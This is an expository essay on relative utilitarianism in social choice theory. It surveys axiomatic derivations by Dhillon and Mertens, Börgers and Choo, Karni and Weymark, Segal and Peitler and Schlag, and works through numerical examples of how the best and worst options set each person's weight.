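This argument gives the best and worst options their special role by elimination. The rule has to divide by something that grows with the unit of utility, and the redundancy condition forbids using anything in the middle of the scale. None of the axioms states that the distance between a person's best and worst options is a good measure of what is at stake for them. Anyone who finds those two options as irrelevant as the middling ones will be pushed back towards Arrow's IIA, and so towards his impossibility theorem.

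Continuity fills a gap in the argument about Carl, which works only when people's preferences differ enough for society's ranking to reveal the ratio of their weights. If three people share Ann's preferences, only their combined weight affects the ranking. Börgers and Choo point out that without continuity, the axioms allow a person's weight to depend on how many others have the same preferences. For example, three people like Ann could have a combined weight of 5, while one alone has a weight of 1. Dhillon and Mertens had remarked in their article that monotonicity by itself makes each weight depend only on that person's own preferences, but Börgers and Choo show that an example in the same article contradicts this.

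Ordinary continuity would be too strong, because relative utilitarianism violates it. In an example from Börgers and Choo, one person scores three options at 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and the other scores them at 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. For every positive ε, however small, society prefers the second option and is indifferent between the other two. When ε is 0, society is indifferent between all three. The mathematician Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1985 that no continuous rule for vNM preferences can both treat people alike and respect unanimity. Dhillon and Mertens therefore needed a special notion of continuity, and Dhillon later wrote that the axiom "has no clear ethical interpretation".

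Even with continuity, as Peitler and Schlag note, the theorem provides no representation when some people have identical or exactly opposed preferences. If Ann's normalised utility is v₁ and Ben's preferences are the reverse of hers, his normalised utility is 1 − v₁, and their weighted sum is (w₁ − w₂)v₁ + w₂. One can then infer from society's ranking which weight is larger, but not their ratio. With only two options, any two people who aren't indifferent have identical or opposed preferences, so one would have to use May's theorem on majority rule instead.

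### Groups within society, and a counterexample

Dhillon tried to do without continuity in the working paper that became her 1998 article. She replaced continuity and monotonicity with the extended Pareto axiom, which applies the Pareto condition to groups. The axiom requires a rule that gives each group a ranking based only on its own members' preferences. If society is divided into two groups and both rank p at least as high as q, society must do the same. If one of them also strictly prefers p, society must strictly prefer p. A group whose members are all indifferent between all options must itself be indifferent.

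Her motivation is that many voting systems work in stages. Suppose a country consists of two states, each with its own procedure for combining its citizens' preferences. If both states favour p, it would be odd for the country to choose q. Ordinary Pareto doesn't rule this out, because each state may contain citizens who prefer q.

The axiom connects different profiles, although it seems to be about groups within one profile. If everyone outside G₁ becomes indifferent between all options, G₂ is indifferent too, so society has to follow G₁. The ranking of G₁ must therefore be the one that society would have if everyone else were indifferent.

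Dhillon's first theorem is that, under extended Pareto, each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences. It requires at least four people and four options, and utilities that vary in more than two independent directions. In her second theorem, she added anonymity and weak IIA* and derived relative utilitarianism using the argument about k and the range given above.

*A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) refutes part (A) of the first of these theorems, the claim that extended Pareto holds exactly when each person's weight depends only on their own preferences. The published theorem omitted the restriction to sufficiently varied profiles, but Dhillon confirmed to Börgers and Choo that she had intended it, and the counterexample works with this restriction in place.

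Extended Pareto holds if each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences, because each group can then rank lotteries by its members' weighted total, and the two groups' totals add up to society's total. This half of the claim is true, so the counterexample must be a rule that satisfies extended Pareto but has no such weights.

The proof of the second theorem fails because it relies on the first, but the theorem could still be true. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo write that they don't know whether the main result can be repaired, and Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, also leaves open whether it is correct. Relative utilitarianism does satisfy Dhillon's axioms, but a proof that no other rule satisfies them is still missing. Her derivation of the range remains valid for any rule whose weights depend only on each person's own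 preferences, whatever the reason for that dependence. Börgers and Choo raise no such objection to the theorem of Dhillon and Mertens, which uses monotonicity and continuity in place of extended Pareto.

### Revealing the weights through a planner's choices

Börgers and Choo avoid groups by imposing the needed property directly on a planner's rate of exchange between people's chances of their best options. Suppose the planner satisfies the vNM axioms and the Pareto condition, and is indifferent between two lotteries p and q. Ann prefers p, Ben prefers q, and everyone else is indifferent. The planner's rate of exchange is then

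(v_Ann(p) − v_Ann(q)) / (v_Ben(q) − v_Ben(p)) = w_Ben / w_Ann

The numerator is Ann's loss from moving from p to q, and the denominator is Ben's gain. Because the planner is indifferent, Ann's weighted loss equals Ben's weighted gain, so the ratio equals Ben's weight divided by Ann's. Any other suitable pair of lotteries would give the same rate.

Suppose, as before, that Ann scores x, y and z at 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben scores them at 0.2, 1 and 0. The planner is indifferent between a 65% chance of x and a 35% chance of y, with z otherwise. Carl and everyone else are also indifferent between these two lotteries. Moving from the first lottery to the second lowers Ann's expected score from 0.65 to 0.21, a loss of 0.44, and raises Ben's from 0.13 to 0.35, a gain of 0.22. Since the planner is indifferent even though Ann's loss is twice Ben's gain, Ben must have twice Ann's weight.

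Three axioms together rule this out. The separability axiom requires the rate of exchange between Ann and Ben to depend only on their own preferences, so it must not change when Carl's preferences change. This excludes the protection of minorities, since a person's weight can no longer depend on how unusual their preferences are. Harsanyi had defended a similar condition by arguing that social choices should depend only on the interests of the individuals directly affected. His argument is moral, even though the axiom restricts what the planner may take into account.

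The invariance axiom is a version of independence of redundant alternatives. Suppose everyone except Ann is indifferent between a, b and c, and Ann ranks b between a and c. If she changes her mind about b but still ranks it between them, the rate of exchange between her and anyone else must stay the same. The axiom applies directly only when everyone else is indifferent between the three options. But separability implies that Ann's contribution to the rate doesn't depend on other people's preferences, so we can choose preferences for them that meet this condition.

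Börgers and Choo then connect any two of Ann's possible preferences through a series of small changes. In their example, Ann at first scores a to e at 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and ends up scoring them at 0.1, 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. She can get there in five steps:

1. She raises c to 1, level with a.
2. She lowers a to 0.1.
3. She lowers b to 0, level with e.
4. She raises e to 0.2.
5. She raises d to 0.5.

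At each step, one option moves while another stays at 1 and a third stays at 0. The invariance axiom therefore applies each time, so Ann's weight ends up unchanged.

Finally, anonymity makes the weights equal, because it requires the social ranking to stay the same when people exchange preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben exchange preferences in the example above. By separability and invariance, Ben still has twice Ann's weight. The 65% chance of x now gives Ann 0.13 and Ben 0.65, for a weighted total of 0.13 + 2 × 0.65 = 1.43. The 35% chance of y gives them 0.35 and 0.21, for a total of 0.77. The planner, who was indifferent before, now prefers the first lottery, which violates anonymity. The same conflict arises for any ratio of weights other than 1. With equal weights, the totals are 0.78 and 0.56 both before and after the exchange.

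This simple proof applies only to a restricted set of profiles. Each person must have a pair of lotteries that differ in value for that person alone, since otherwise some rates of exchange might not exist. This requires more options than people, and it excludes profiles in which two people have the same preferences. Ann and Ben therefore have no possible preferences in common, so an exact exchange like the one above can't occur in the theorem. Börgers and Choo instead use an approximate form of anonymity, in which nearly exchanged preferences must produce nearly exchanged rates.

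They also need at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They find the second requirement reasonable because there are probably many more possible income tax codes than citizens of the United States. The permitted profiles come arbitrarily close to every profile in which nobody is completely indifferent. In 2017 Börgers and Choo called it an open question whether natural axioms could single out the rule for all profiles. Peitler and Schlag have since proved a theorem that covers all profiles, including those with identical or opposed preferences.

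Börgers and Choo present their axioms as possible descriptions of how a planner behaves, which choices could confirm or refute, rather than recommending them. If a planner is indifferent between the 65% chance of x and the 35% chance of y, their theorem implies only that at least one of the axioms is false of this planner, not that the planner has made a mistake.

### How anonymity equalises ranges

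In all these derivations, the redundancy condition (or its counterpart, invariance) ties each person's weight to their utility range, and anonymity makes the ranges count equally. Dhillon observes that she starts without any comparisons between people and ends with full comparability. If she had to credit one axiom for this, she writes, it would be anonymity, because it rules out different scales for different individuals.

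Under anonymity, it doesn't matter who has which preferences. This is a much more demanding axiom than it looks, because the profile contains only preferences. As Marchant points out about a similar framework, two people with the same vNM preferences must count equally even if one of them gains more wellbeing than the other. Suppose Ann and Ben rank all lotteries over concert tickets in the same way, but music moves Ben far more deeply. An impartial planner could give Ben's preferences more weight, and would do the same for Ann if her feelings were the deeper ones. This planner violates anonymity, because exchanging Ann's and Ben's preferences doesn't exchange their feelings. The equality of ranges therefore depends on both a moral premise about persons and a restriction to information about preferences, and someone can accept the premise but reject the restriction.

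Marchant's own theorem uses a separate axiom to equalise people's utility ranges. His rule selects a set of winning options instead of ranking lotteries, and the group may vary in size. He first characterises a family of rules that add up vNM utilities, each scaling them differently. One of these rules gives each person a range equal to the number of levels they distinguish among the options. Someone who sorts the options into ten levels then has five times the range of someone who sorts them into two. This rule treats people anonymously, but it breaks the redundancy condition because adding a level in the middle raises a person's weight.

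Marchant singles out relative utilitarianism by adding an axiom called ordinal comparability. It requires that when there are only two people, and the best option for each is the worst for the other, either both of these options win or neither does. One person's gain from moving between the two options must then equal the other's loss, so everyone's range must be the same. The equality of ranges comes from a judgement about fairness between two people with opposite extremes, and the axiom is little more than relative utilitarianism applied to that case. Marchant doesn't claim that his axioms are compelling. He suggests that a planner who rejects ordinal comparability could look for two particular options that mean the same to everyone and use those to set the scale.

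## Can equal weights be derived from a single profile?

The axioms in the previous section restrict what society would prefer if people changed their minds or exchanged preferences. But a town choosing a site for a hospital might need only a ranking for the preferences its residents actually have. In the single-profile approach, we keep those preferences fixed, as Harsanyi did, and ask what impartiality requires of the social ranking for them alone.

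In 1998 Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont wrote that it seemed impossible to derive equal weights without anonymity or some other condition connecting different profiles. In *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* (2024), Edi Karni and John Weymark prove that Harsanyi's premises and a single axiom about conflicts between two people are enough, provided that people's preferences differ sufficiently. Weymark also developed Sen's objection that vNM utility might not measure wellbeing. He and Karni get around that objection, without refuting it, by making a moral judgement about which numbers should count as gains.

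### Conflicts between two people

It is hard to say what impartiality requires when thousands of people disagree to different degrees. Karni and Weymark therefore restrict their axiom to cases in which one person prefers lottery p to lottery q, another prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent between them. If the opposing preferences are equally strong, the axiom requires society to be indifferent too.

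Karni and Weymark define strength of preference using normalised utility. If v is Ann's normalised utility, her strength of preference for p over q is v(p) − v(q). Since normalised utilities can be read as probabilities, they also describe this difference as how much of her chance of the best option Ann would give up to have p instead of q.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl score two lotteries as follows.

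| | p | q | Change from q to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Carl | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Ann prefers p with a strength of 0.3, Ben prefers q with the same strength, and Carl doesn't mind. The impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent between p and q.

An egalitarian might disagree, because q brings Ann and Ben closer together while p leaves Ben at 0.2. The economist R. Raschka, who uses a similar axiom, argues that society has only two reasons to favour one side in such a conflict: the gain and the loss differ in size, or one person is worse off than the other. If we can't compare how well off people are, only the first reason can apply. Karni and Weymark's axiom also takes no account of who is worse off. Leaving this out rules out nothing more in their theorem, because Harsanyi's premises already require a weighted sum, in which a gain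 of 0.3 counts the same wherever on the scale it starts.

### From one tie to equal weights

The theorem assumes that every individual's preferences, and society's, satisfy the vNM axioms. It also assumes Independent Prospects, a condition Börgers and Choo used, which says that for each person there are two lotteries that differ in value for that person and for nobody else. Under these assumptions, the social ranking satisfies the Pareto condition and the impartiality axiom if and only if it is the relative utilitarian ranking.

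By Harsanyi's theorem, society ranks lotteries by a sum of normalised utilities with positive weights. Write w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights of Ann, Ben and Carl. Since society is indifferent between p and q,

0.7w₁ + 0.2w₂ + 0.6w₃ = 0.4w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.6w₃

Carl's terms cancel, which leaves 0.3w₁ = 0.3w₂, so Ann and Ben have equal weights. If Ben had a weight of 2 and the others 1, the totals would be 1.7 for p and 2.0 for q, and society would prefer q, siding with Ben even though his preference is no stronger than Ann's. The same argument works for any two people. Conversely, relative utilitarianism satisfies both conditions, because equal and opposite changes cancel in an unweighted sum.

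One tie between Ann and Ben is enough to fix their relative weights, because Harsanyi's weights are the same for all lotteries. To rank every lottery, a society of 100 people needs only 99 such ties, each linking one more person to those already compared.

The proof also requires a suitable conflict between every two people, and Karni and Weymark use Independent Prospects to show that one exists. Suppose there are two lotteries that only Ann cares about, 0.6 apart on her scale, and two that only Ben cares about, 0.9 apart on his. We first replace Ben's better lottery with a two-thirds chance of it and a one-third chance of his worse one, which reduces his gap from 0.9 to 0.6.

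A coin toss then combines the two pairs. In lottery p, heads yields the better of Ann's two lotteries and tails yields the worse of Ben's. In lottery q, heads yields the worse of Ann's and tails yields the better of Ben's, which is the mixture. Ann prefers p by 0.3, which is half of 0.6, and Ben prefers q by the same amount. Everyone else is indifferent, so this is a conflict of the kind in the table.

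Karni and Weymark call Independent Prospects a mild assumption. It is certainly milder than the usual requirement in single-profile theorems that, for every way people could order three options, the set contains three options they do order that way. For three people, this means 216 patterns, even without ties.

Independent Prospects is still a serious restriction. It requires more options than people, so it can't hold for a town of 10,000 residents with three possible hospital sites, unless the options also specify many other things that matter to individual residents. It also fails if Carl shares all of Ann's preferences. Whenever Ann and Ben disagree about two lotteries, Carl isn't indifferent between them, so the axiom doesn't apply to Ann and Ben. For the same reason it doesn't apply to Carl and Ben, and Ann and Carl never disagree. Society could then give Ann and Carl a combined weight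 of 1 or 5 against Ben's 1 and still satisfy every premise. Relative utilitarianism would give them 2. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that two people who agree count twice as much as one, which many people would consider basic to treating everyone equally.

Independent Prospects also fails when preferences are exactly opposed, but this does not matter in a society of two people. If Ben's preferences are the reverse of Ann's, he loses whatever she gains on the normalised scale. The axiom alone then makes society indifferent between all lotteries, and so does relative utilitarianism.

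If people's preferences change, we can apply the theorem again to the new profile. As long as Independent Prospects still holds, the weights are equal again, so society can't switch to different weights, which Harsanyi's premises alone would allow. Mongin and d'Aspremont's claim was therefore too strong. But the definition of strength partly replaces axioms that link profiles, because it applies the same formula to everyone's preferences under every profile. A society that changed the formula whenever preferences changed could also change the weights.

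Karni and Weymark also reason in the opposite direction from Börgers and Choo, who start from a planner's indifference and infer how the planner trades one person's gains for another's. Karni and Weymark start from a judgement that two people's claims are equally strong and infer that society should be indifferent.

### Trading places

In *Impartiality*, Karni (1998) had already derived relative utilitarianism for a single profile by comparing levels of utility rather than strengths of preference. He assumes that people are equally well off if they each have the same chance of getting their best option and otherwise get their worst. For example, a 70% chance of Ann's best option and a 30% chance of her worst are as good for her as the same chances of Ben's best and worst options are for him.

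Karni's axiom applies to allocations, which may give each person a different lottery. Suppose one allocation gives Ben a lottery he finds as good as a 70% chance of his best option, and gives Carl one he finds as good as a 40% chance of his. In a second allocation, Ben's and Carl's levels are swapped and everyone else's lottery is unchanged. The axiom requires an impartial observer to be indifferent between the two allocations.

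As Karni and Weymark explain, this tie doesn't depend on how we measure the distance between the two levels. On the normalised scale, Ben loses 0.3 and Carl gains 0.3. If we squared everyone's scores, the levels would become 0.49 and 0.16, and both changes would be 0.33. In the earlier conflict between Ann and Ben, squaring would make her gain 0.33 and his loss 0.21, so that tie does depend on the scale. An egalitarian could also accept Karni's axiom, because both allocations have one person at each level.

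To rely on the weaker moral judgement, Karni needs an infinite set of options for his full theorem, and he must compare allocations that a real decision might never offer. A town can't build the hospital in one place for Ben and in another for Carl. Such combinations make sense as thought experiments, and Börgers and Choo place Karni's theorem in the setting of Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism, where an observer chooses without knowing which person they will be. But the assumption that equal chances of one's best option produce equal levels of utility is no easier to verify than the assumption that they produce equal gains.

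### Equally bad dictatorships

Like Karni and Weymark, Uzi Segal holds preferences fixed, but he varies the quantities of the resources to be divided. In *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (2000), he gives axioms under which the best policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities. In the key axiom, everyone agrees that always giving everything to one person is as bad as always giving everything to another. It follows that each person's weight is the inverse of the highest utility they could get from society's resources.

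Suppose the quantities are fixed and Ann and Ben care only about their own shares. Ann would get a utility of 100 from having everything and Ben would get 10, while each would get 0 from having nothing. With weights w₁ for Ann and w₂ for Ben, giving everything to Ann has a social value of 100w₁, and giving everything to Ben has a value of 10w₂. If these values are equal, Ben's weight must be ten times Ann's. Relative utilitarianism assigns the same relative weights, since each person's best option is having everything and their worst is having nothing.

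In this simple case, Segal's axiom is closely related to the impartiality axiom. If everything goes to Ben instead of Ann, her normalised utility falls from 1 to 0, his rises from 0 to 1, and everyone else still has nothing. Both axioms require a tie between the two allocations, but Segal can state his without mentioning a scale or a strength of preference. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) derives the method from axioms of fairness and consistency between bargainers, and describes this result as closely analogous to Segal's.

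Segal's axiom is attractive as a principle of fairness between people with no special claims, but less so if the resources include a medicine that would save Ben's life and is of little use to Ann. Giving everything to Ann then seems worse than giving everything to Ben, and anyone who thinks so will reject the axiom. The axiom also doesn't apply directly to a decision like where to build the hospital, since nobody can take everything and two people may have the same favourite site.

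The axiom also does not imply that dictatorships are worse than sharing. If Ann and Ben divide 100 units and both are risk-neutral, their normalised utilities add up to 1 under any division, so giving everything to Ann ties with an even split. If Ann dislikes risk, like the cautious person in the earlier example, sharing can have a higher total than either dictatorship. Whether sharing is better therefore depends on the shape of people's utility functions.

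### Is the argument circular?

An obvious objection to Karni and Weymark's theorem is that it yields equal weights because it assumes the 0-to-1 scale. In a 2023 draft, Karni and Weymark acknowledge that people's preferences don't require this way of measuring utility differences. One could, for example, double one person's differences or cube another's.

Suppose we double Ann's. An improvement of only 0.15 on her normalised scale now has a strength of 0.3, the same as Ben's 0.3. The axiom then requires a tie when Ann gains 0.15 and Ben loses 0.3, which means that 0.15w₁ = 0.3w₂, so Ann has twice Ben's weight. More generally, if we multiply Ann's normalised differences by s₁ and Ben's by s₂ before comparing them, the same proof gives

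w₁ / w₂ = s₁ / s₂

Any positive factors we choose for measuring strength become the weights. The weights are equal in Karni and Weymark's theorem because both factors are 1.

If we instead cube only Ben's differences, his loss of 0.5 matches a gain of 0.125 for Ann, and the tie requires her weight to be 4 times his. But his loss of 0.2 matches a gain of 0.008, which requires her weight to be 25 times his. No fixed pair of weights satisfies both requirements, so this measure conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Cubing everybody's differences would change nothing, because the cubes are equal exactly when the differences are. Harsanyi's premises therefore exclude measures that transform one person's scale nonlinearly relative to another's, but allow any choice of units.

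Karni and Weymark offer three arguments for their measure, all of which they admit are contentious. First, a difference in probability is a natural measure of intensity, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested. Second, the measure is simple to compute, because the utility of a lottery follows from the utilities of its prizes. Third, it preserves equal claims when we mix lotteries. If society chooses between a 75% chance of p (otherwise q) and a 25% chance of p (otherwise q), Ann's gain and Ben's loss both shrink from 0.3 to 0.15, so their claims remain equal.

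The arguments from simplicity and from mixing would work just as well if we doubled Ann's scale, because her utilities would still be easy to average and mixing would still shrink both claims in proportion. The argument from naturalness does favour probabilities as a unit for each person, but Karni and Weymark say explicitly that comparability between people is an additional assumption.

Their draft suggests one reply to the charge of circularity. The impartiality axiom applies only to conflicts in which two people have equally strong preferences and nobody else is affected, but together with the other axioms it determines the whole social ranking. This helps someone who finds two-person conflicts easier to judge than larger ones, but not someone who doubts that Ann's 0.3 equals Ben's 0.3, because that doubt is just as serious when only two people are involved.

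A better reply is that we can state the premise without choosing a scale. Suppose a change lowers Ben's chance of getting his best option rather than his worst by exactly as much as it raises Ann's chance of getting hers. Should society be indifferent? People can consider this question directly, just as they can consider Segal's question about dictatorships, and either answer is consistent. Someone who answers yes has made a substantive judgement, and a complete ranking follows from it by the theorem. The argument isn't circular in the sense of assuming relative utilitarianism outright, but that judgement contains most of what a critic would dispute.

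The axiom adds a requirement beyond the choice of scale. Shareholders who accept the scale might agree that Ann and Ben have equally strong preferences about a merger, but reject the axiom and side with Ben because he owns more shares. Karni (2003), in *Impartiality and interpersonal comparisons of variations in well-being*, describes impartiality as "equal treatment of equal claims", and leaves open what makes claims equal. Karni and Weymark's scale specifies this, and their axiom then requires equal treatment. Once we accept Harsanyi's premises and the scale, only the relative weights remain to be determined, and the axiom makes them equal.

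The single-profile theorem therefore gives no independent reason to measure gains by the range. Dhillon and Mertens derive the range from conditions on how society responds to changes in preferences, but Karni and Weymark put it into their definition of strength. They defend this definition by citing the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". On this view, we should treat people as equally capable of wellbeing even if they are not. Karni and Weymark don't claim that their axioms make a compelling case for using relative utilitarianism.

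Robbins's postulate is also about people, whereas the range depends on both people and options. Suppose we add to the reference set an option that is twice as far above Ann's worst option as her previous best was. Her scores for p and q fall from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.35 and 0.2, so the strength of her preference for p halves to 0.15. If Ben's best and worst options stay the same, he still prefers q by 0.3, and society now prefers q instead of being indifferent. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that a new option can change the ranking of the old ones in this way. Ann's capacity for satisfaction hasn't changed, so treating people's capacities as equal can't explain why her preference should now count for half as much.

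## Which options should set the minimum and the maximum?

In the last example, adding an option widened Ann's scale and halved the strength of her preference. The natural scale seems to run from the worst result she could attain to the best, but "attainable" has several meanings. Suppose Ann's utility for everything that could conceivably happen runs from 0 to 100. The acts open to her town today could leave her anywhere from 20 to 80, depending on luck, and their expected utilities for her run from 40 to 60. If one act's expected utility for her is 10 higher than another's, her normalised gain is 0.1 when the scale covers everything conceivable, about 0.17 when it covers the possible outcomes of today's acts, and 0.5 when it covers only their expected utilities.

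If everyone's range shrank in the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. But suppose Ben's expected utilities from the acts open today run from 0 to 100. Switching from the widest range to the range of expected utilities then leaves Ben's weight unchanged and multiplies Ann's by five.

Peitler and Schlag distinguish between the menu, which is the set of options feasible in the decision at hand, and a larger set of possible options, some of which may not be feasible now. They call a rule that normalises over the larger set "setting-contingent", so we can call that set the setting. Much of the dispute about relative utilitarianism is about whether the minimum and maximum should come from the menu or the setting.

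### Arrow's objection

The following case illustrates Arrow's objection, which Gonczarowski and Segev report, that an inferior option can change how the others rank.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Carl | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Total after deleting z | 2 | 1 | |

With all three options in the reference set, y wins by 2.8 to 2.5. Deleting z makes x win by 2 to 1, even though it should make no difference because everyone ranks z last. Without z, y is the worst option for Ann and Ben, and x is the worst for Carl. Moving from x to y then lowers Ann's and Ben's normalised utilities by 1 each instead of 0.1, while Carl's gain only doubles, from 0.5 to 1.

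Ann's preferences about z are evidence of how much she cares about the difference between x and y, even though z is useless as a choice. She would take y for certain over a gamble on x that carried more than a 10% risk of z. A defender of the method can therefore reply that z should stay in the reference set even when nobody can choose it, because people still have preferences about z when it is unavailable.

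### Two conditions in Arrow's theorem

Arrow required the social ranking of x and y to depend only on people's preferences between x and y. Peitler and Schlag separate this requirement into two conditions. IIA, as they use the name, is the condition that society's ranking of the options on the menu doesn't depend on preferences about options outside it. Menu independence is the condition that removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of those that remain. Arrow assumed menu independence without listing it, because he used a single social ranking to determine the choice from every menu. Together, the two conditions imply his requirement. If only x and y are on the menu, their ranking depends only on preferences between them, by IIA, and it stays the same on every larger menu, by menu independence.

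In Arrow's case, only the menu changes. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example in which the menu stays fixed and one person's preferences change. One person scores three options at 1, 0 and 0, and another scores them at 1/3, 1 and 0, so the first option beats the second by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's score for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although neither person has changed their order of these two. As the paper points out, this violates the pairwise requirement. It is compatible with IIA as Peitler and Schlag define it, provided that all three options are on the menu.

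Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule satisfies IIA and menu independence together with the vNM axioms, the Pareto condition and anonymity. They regard the vNM axioms, Pareto and anonymity as indispensable, so they weaken one of the other two conditions. Sen had already shown in 1993 that giving up menu independence while keeping the pairwise requirement doesn't remove the impossibility.

### Comparable options

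Both of their weakened axioms use the idea of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a set if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the set, though the lottery may differ from person to person. This means the option lies between each person's best and worst options in the set, so adding it wouldn't widen anyone's range.

Suppose we add to Arrow's case an option w that Ann and Ben score at 0.95 and Carl scores at 0.6. Ann and Ben find w as good as a 50–50 lottery between x and y, while Carl finds it as good as an 80% chance of x and a 20% chance of y. So w is comparable to x and y. It isn't redundant in Dhillon and Mertens's sense, because no single lottery over x and y is as good as w for all three people. The option z isn't comparable to x and y, because no lottery over them is as bad as z for anybody.

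Both theorems assume the vNM axioms, the Pareto condition and anonymity. If we also keep IIA but require menu independence only when comparable options are removed, the only possible rule is relative utilitarianism with the menu as the reference set. If we instead keep menu independence but weaken IIA so that society ignores preferences about options outside the menu only when those options are comparable to the rest, the only possible rule is relative utilitarianism with the whole setting as the reference set.

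To see why the weights are equal in the first theorem, take the menu x, y and z. By IIA, we may suppose that three more options exist outside the menu. Option e is as good for Ann as her best option on the menu, and as bad for Ben and Carl as their worst options on it. Option f favours Ben in the same way, and g favours Carl.

Suppose a menu contains only e, f and g, and society prefers e to f. If Ann and Ben exchanged preferences, anonymity would require society to go on preferring e, although e is now Ben's favourite and f is Ann's. But the new case differs from the original only in that the labels e and f are swapped, so if labels don't matter, society should now prefer f. To satisfy both requirements, society must be indifferent between e and f. Peitler and Schlag derive, rather than assume, that labels don't matter for menus of this kind, by adding exact copies of the options and then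 removing the originals.

Adding x, y and z to the menu leaves society indifferent between e and f, because the new options are comparable to e, f and g. By Harsanyi's theorem, society maximises a weighted sum of utilities, so this indifference means Ann and Ben have equal weights. The same reasoning shows that Carl's weight is equal to theirs. Because e, f and g are also comparable to x, y and z, we can then remove them without changing how society ranks the remaining options. Since e, f and g are hypothetical, people's actual preferences needn't be diverse, so the theorem also covers people who agree completely.

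The theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. A town of 10,000 would need 20,004, though only two of them have to be feasible. Some minimum is necessary because the weakened axioms might otherwise not apply to any option. Two options are enough to supply one person's best and worst, so 2n are enough for everyone, and with 2n + 1 at least one is left over that can be compared with the others. With fewer, every option might be the unique best or worst for somebody. Peitler and Schlag construct a rule that gives unequal weights in such cases and still satisfies all the axioms.

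They also show that allowing the removal of only redundant options isn't enough. Their counterexample is a rule that adds 1 to each person's score and finds the lottery with the largest product of the results. Each person's weight is then 1 plus their score in that lottery. Suppose Ann scores e, f and c at 1, 0 and 0.9, and Ben scores them at 0, 1 and 0.6. Without c, the rule selects a coin toss between e and f, so both weights are 1.5 and the two options tie. With c available, the rule selects c, the weights become 1.9 for Ann and 1.6 for Ben, and e beats f. Option c is comparable, so their axiom doesn't allow its removal to change the ranking of e and f. But c isn't redundant, since a lottery over e and f that is worth 0.9 to Ann is worth 0.1 to Ben, not 0.6. Dhillon and Mertens exclude rules like this with monotonicity.

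### Should the menu matter?

In Arrow's case, if we normalise over the menu, y wins when z is available and x wins when it isn't. If we normalise over a setting that contains z, y wins either way, which answers the objection that the ranking shouldn't depend on whether a useless option is available.

The objection applies again when people disagree about which options are possible. Suppose someone adds an option v, which Ann and Ben find exactly as bad as z but which would be a catastrophe for Carl, at −5 on the scale above. Carl's range grows from 1 to 6, so his gain from moving from x to y falls from 0.5 to about 0.08. Ann and Ben still lose 0.1 each, so x now wins by about 2.92 to 2.8, even though nobody would choose v and it need not be available.

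Normalising over the menu can produce a cycle of choices when decisions come one after another. Arrow's 1950 article introduced his problem with a community that expects to face the same kind of choice repeatedly, with some options sometimes unavailable. When only two options are available, normalising over the menu amounts to majority voting. With the earlier rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, a town that considers one change at a time would therefore replace B with A, A with C, and C with B, ending up back at B. A fixed setting produces one ranking for all these decisions, so Peitler and Schlag recommend it for public policy, where officials often decide whether to adopt a single proposal.

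Peitler and Schlag use an example of Sen's to argue for letting the menu matter. Someone at dinner would rather take nothing than the last apple in the basket, but would gladly take an apple if there were two. The second apple changes the person's choice between taking the first one and taking nothing. They suggest that judgements of fairness may likewise depend on which options are feasible.

The analogy is loose because the diner has a reason to treat the two situations differently. Taking the last apple deprives someone else, so we could describe "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. In Arrow's case, x and y are the same for everyone whether or not z is available, and only the social ranking changes.

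Bargaining is a better example. Peitler and Schlag restrict the menu to options that nobody finds worse than a failure to agree. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 0 if negotiations fail. One deal gives Ann 5 and Ben 2.5, another gives Ann 3 and Ben 4, and a third would give Ann 10 and Ben −1,000. Ben would refuse the third deal, so it is left out. Ann's best is then 5 and Ben's is 4, and the first deal beats the second by 1.625 to 1.6. The bargaining solution of Cao, whom Segal credited with the rule, takes each person's maximum over all the deals, including those that someone would refuse. This doubles Ann's range, and the second deal wins by 1.3 to 1.125. Ann then gets 3 instead of 5 because of a deal that Ben would never accept, which is hard to justify.

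### The kindergarten example

The case for counting infeasible options when setting the minimum and maximum is strongest when only two options are feasible and one person has much more at stake than the others. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) imagines choosing between x and y for five children in a kindergarten. Four prefer x and the fifth prefers y, so he favours x. Then he learns that the four would each get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that would be treated only under y. Pearce switches to y, although each child still ranks the two options as he originally thought.

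Normalising over the menu can't justify this switch, because x still wins by 4 to 1.

Peitler and Schlag extend the example with four options that are possible but not feasible. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the other children get 1,001 toys. Peitler and Schlag draw the children's utilities without giving numbers, so suppose any of the children would run at most a 0.1% risk of death to have 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The first four then score x at 1, y at 0.999 and their own death at 0. The fifth scores x at 0 and y at 0.999, since she would get 1,001 toys if one of the others died. The totals are 4 for x and 4.995 for y.

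The exact risk hardly matters. If the children would accept a risk of r for the extra toy, y scores 1 − r for each of them and 5 − 5r in total, which is more than 4 whenever r is below 20%. The result depends much more on which options the planner thinks of. If the planner forgets to include the death of the fourth child, who is healthy, the worst option for that child is having only 1,000 toys. The fourth child's score for y then drops to 0, so x has the higher total, 4 to 3.996, and the method would have the planner let the sick child die.

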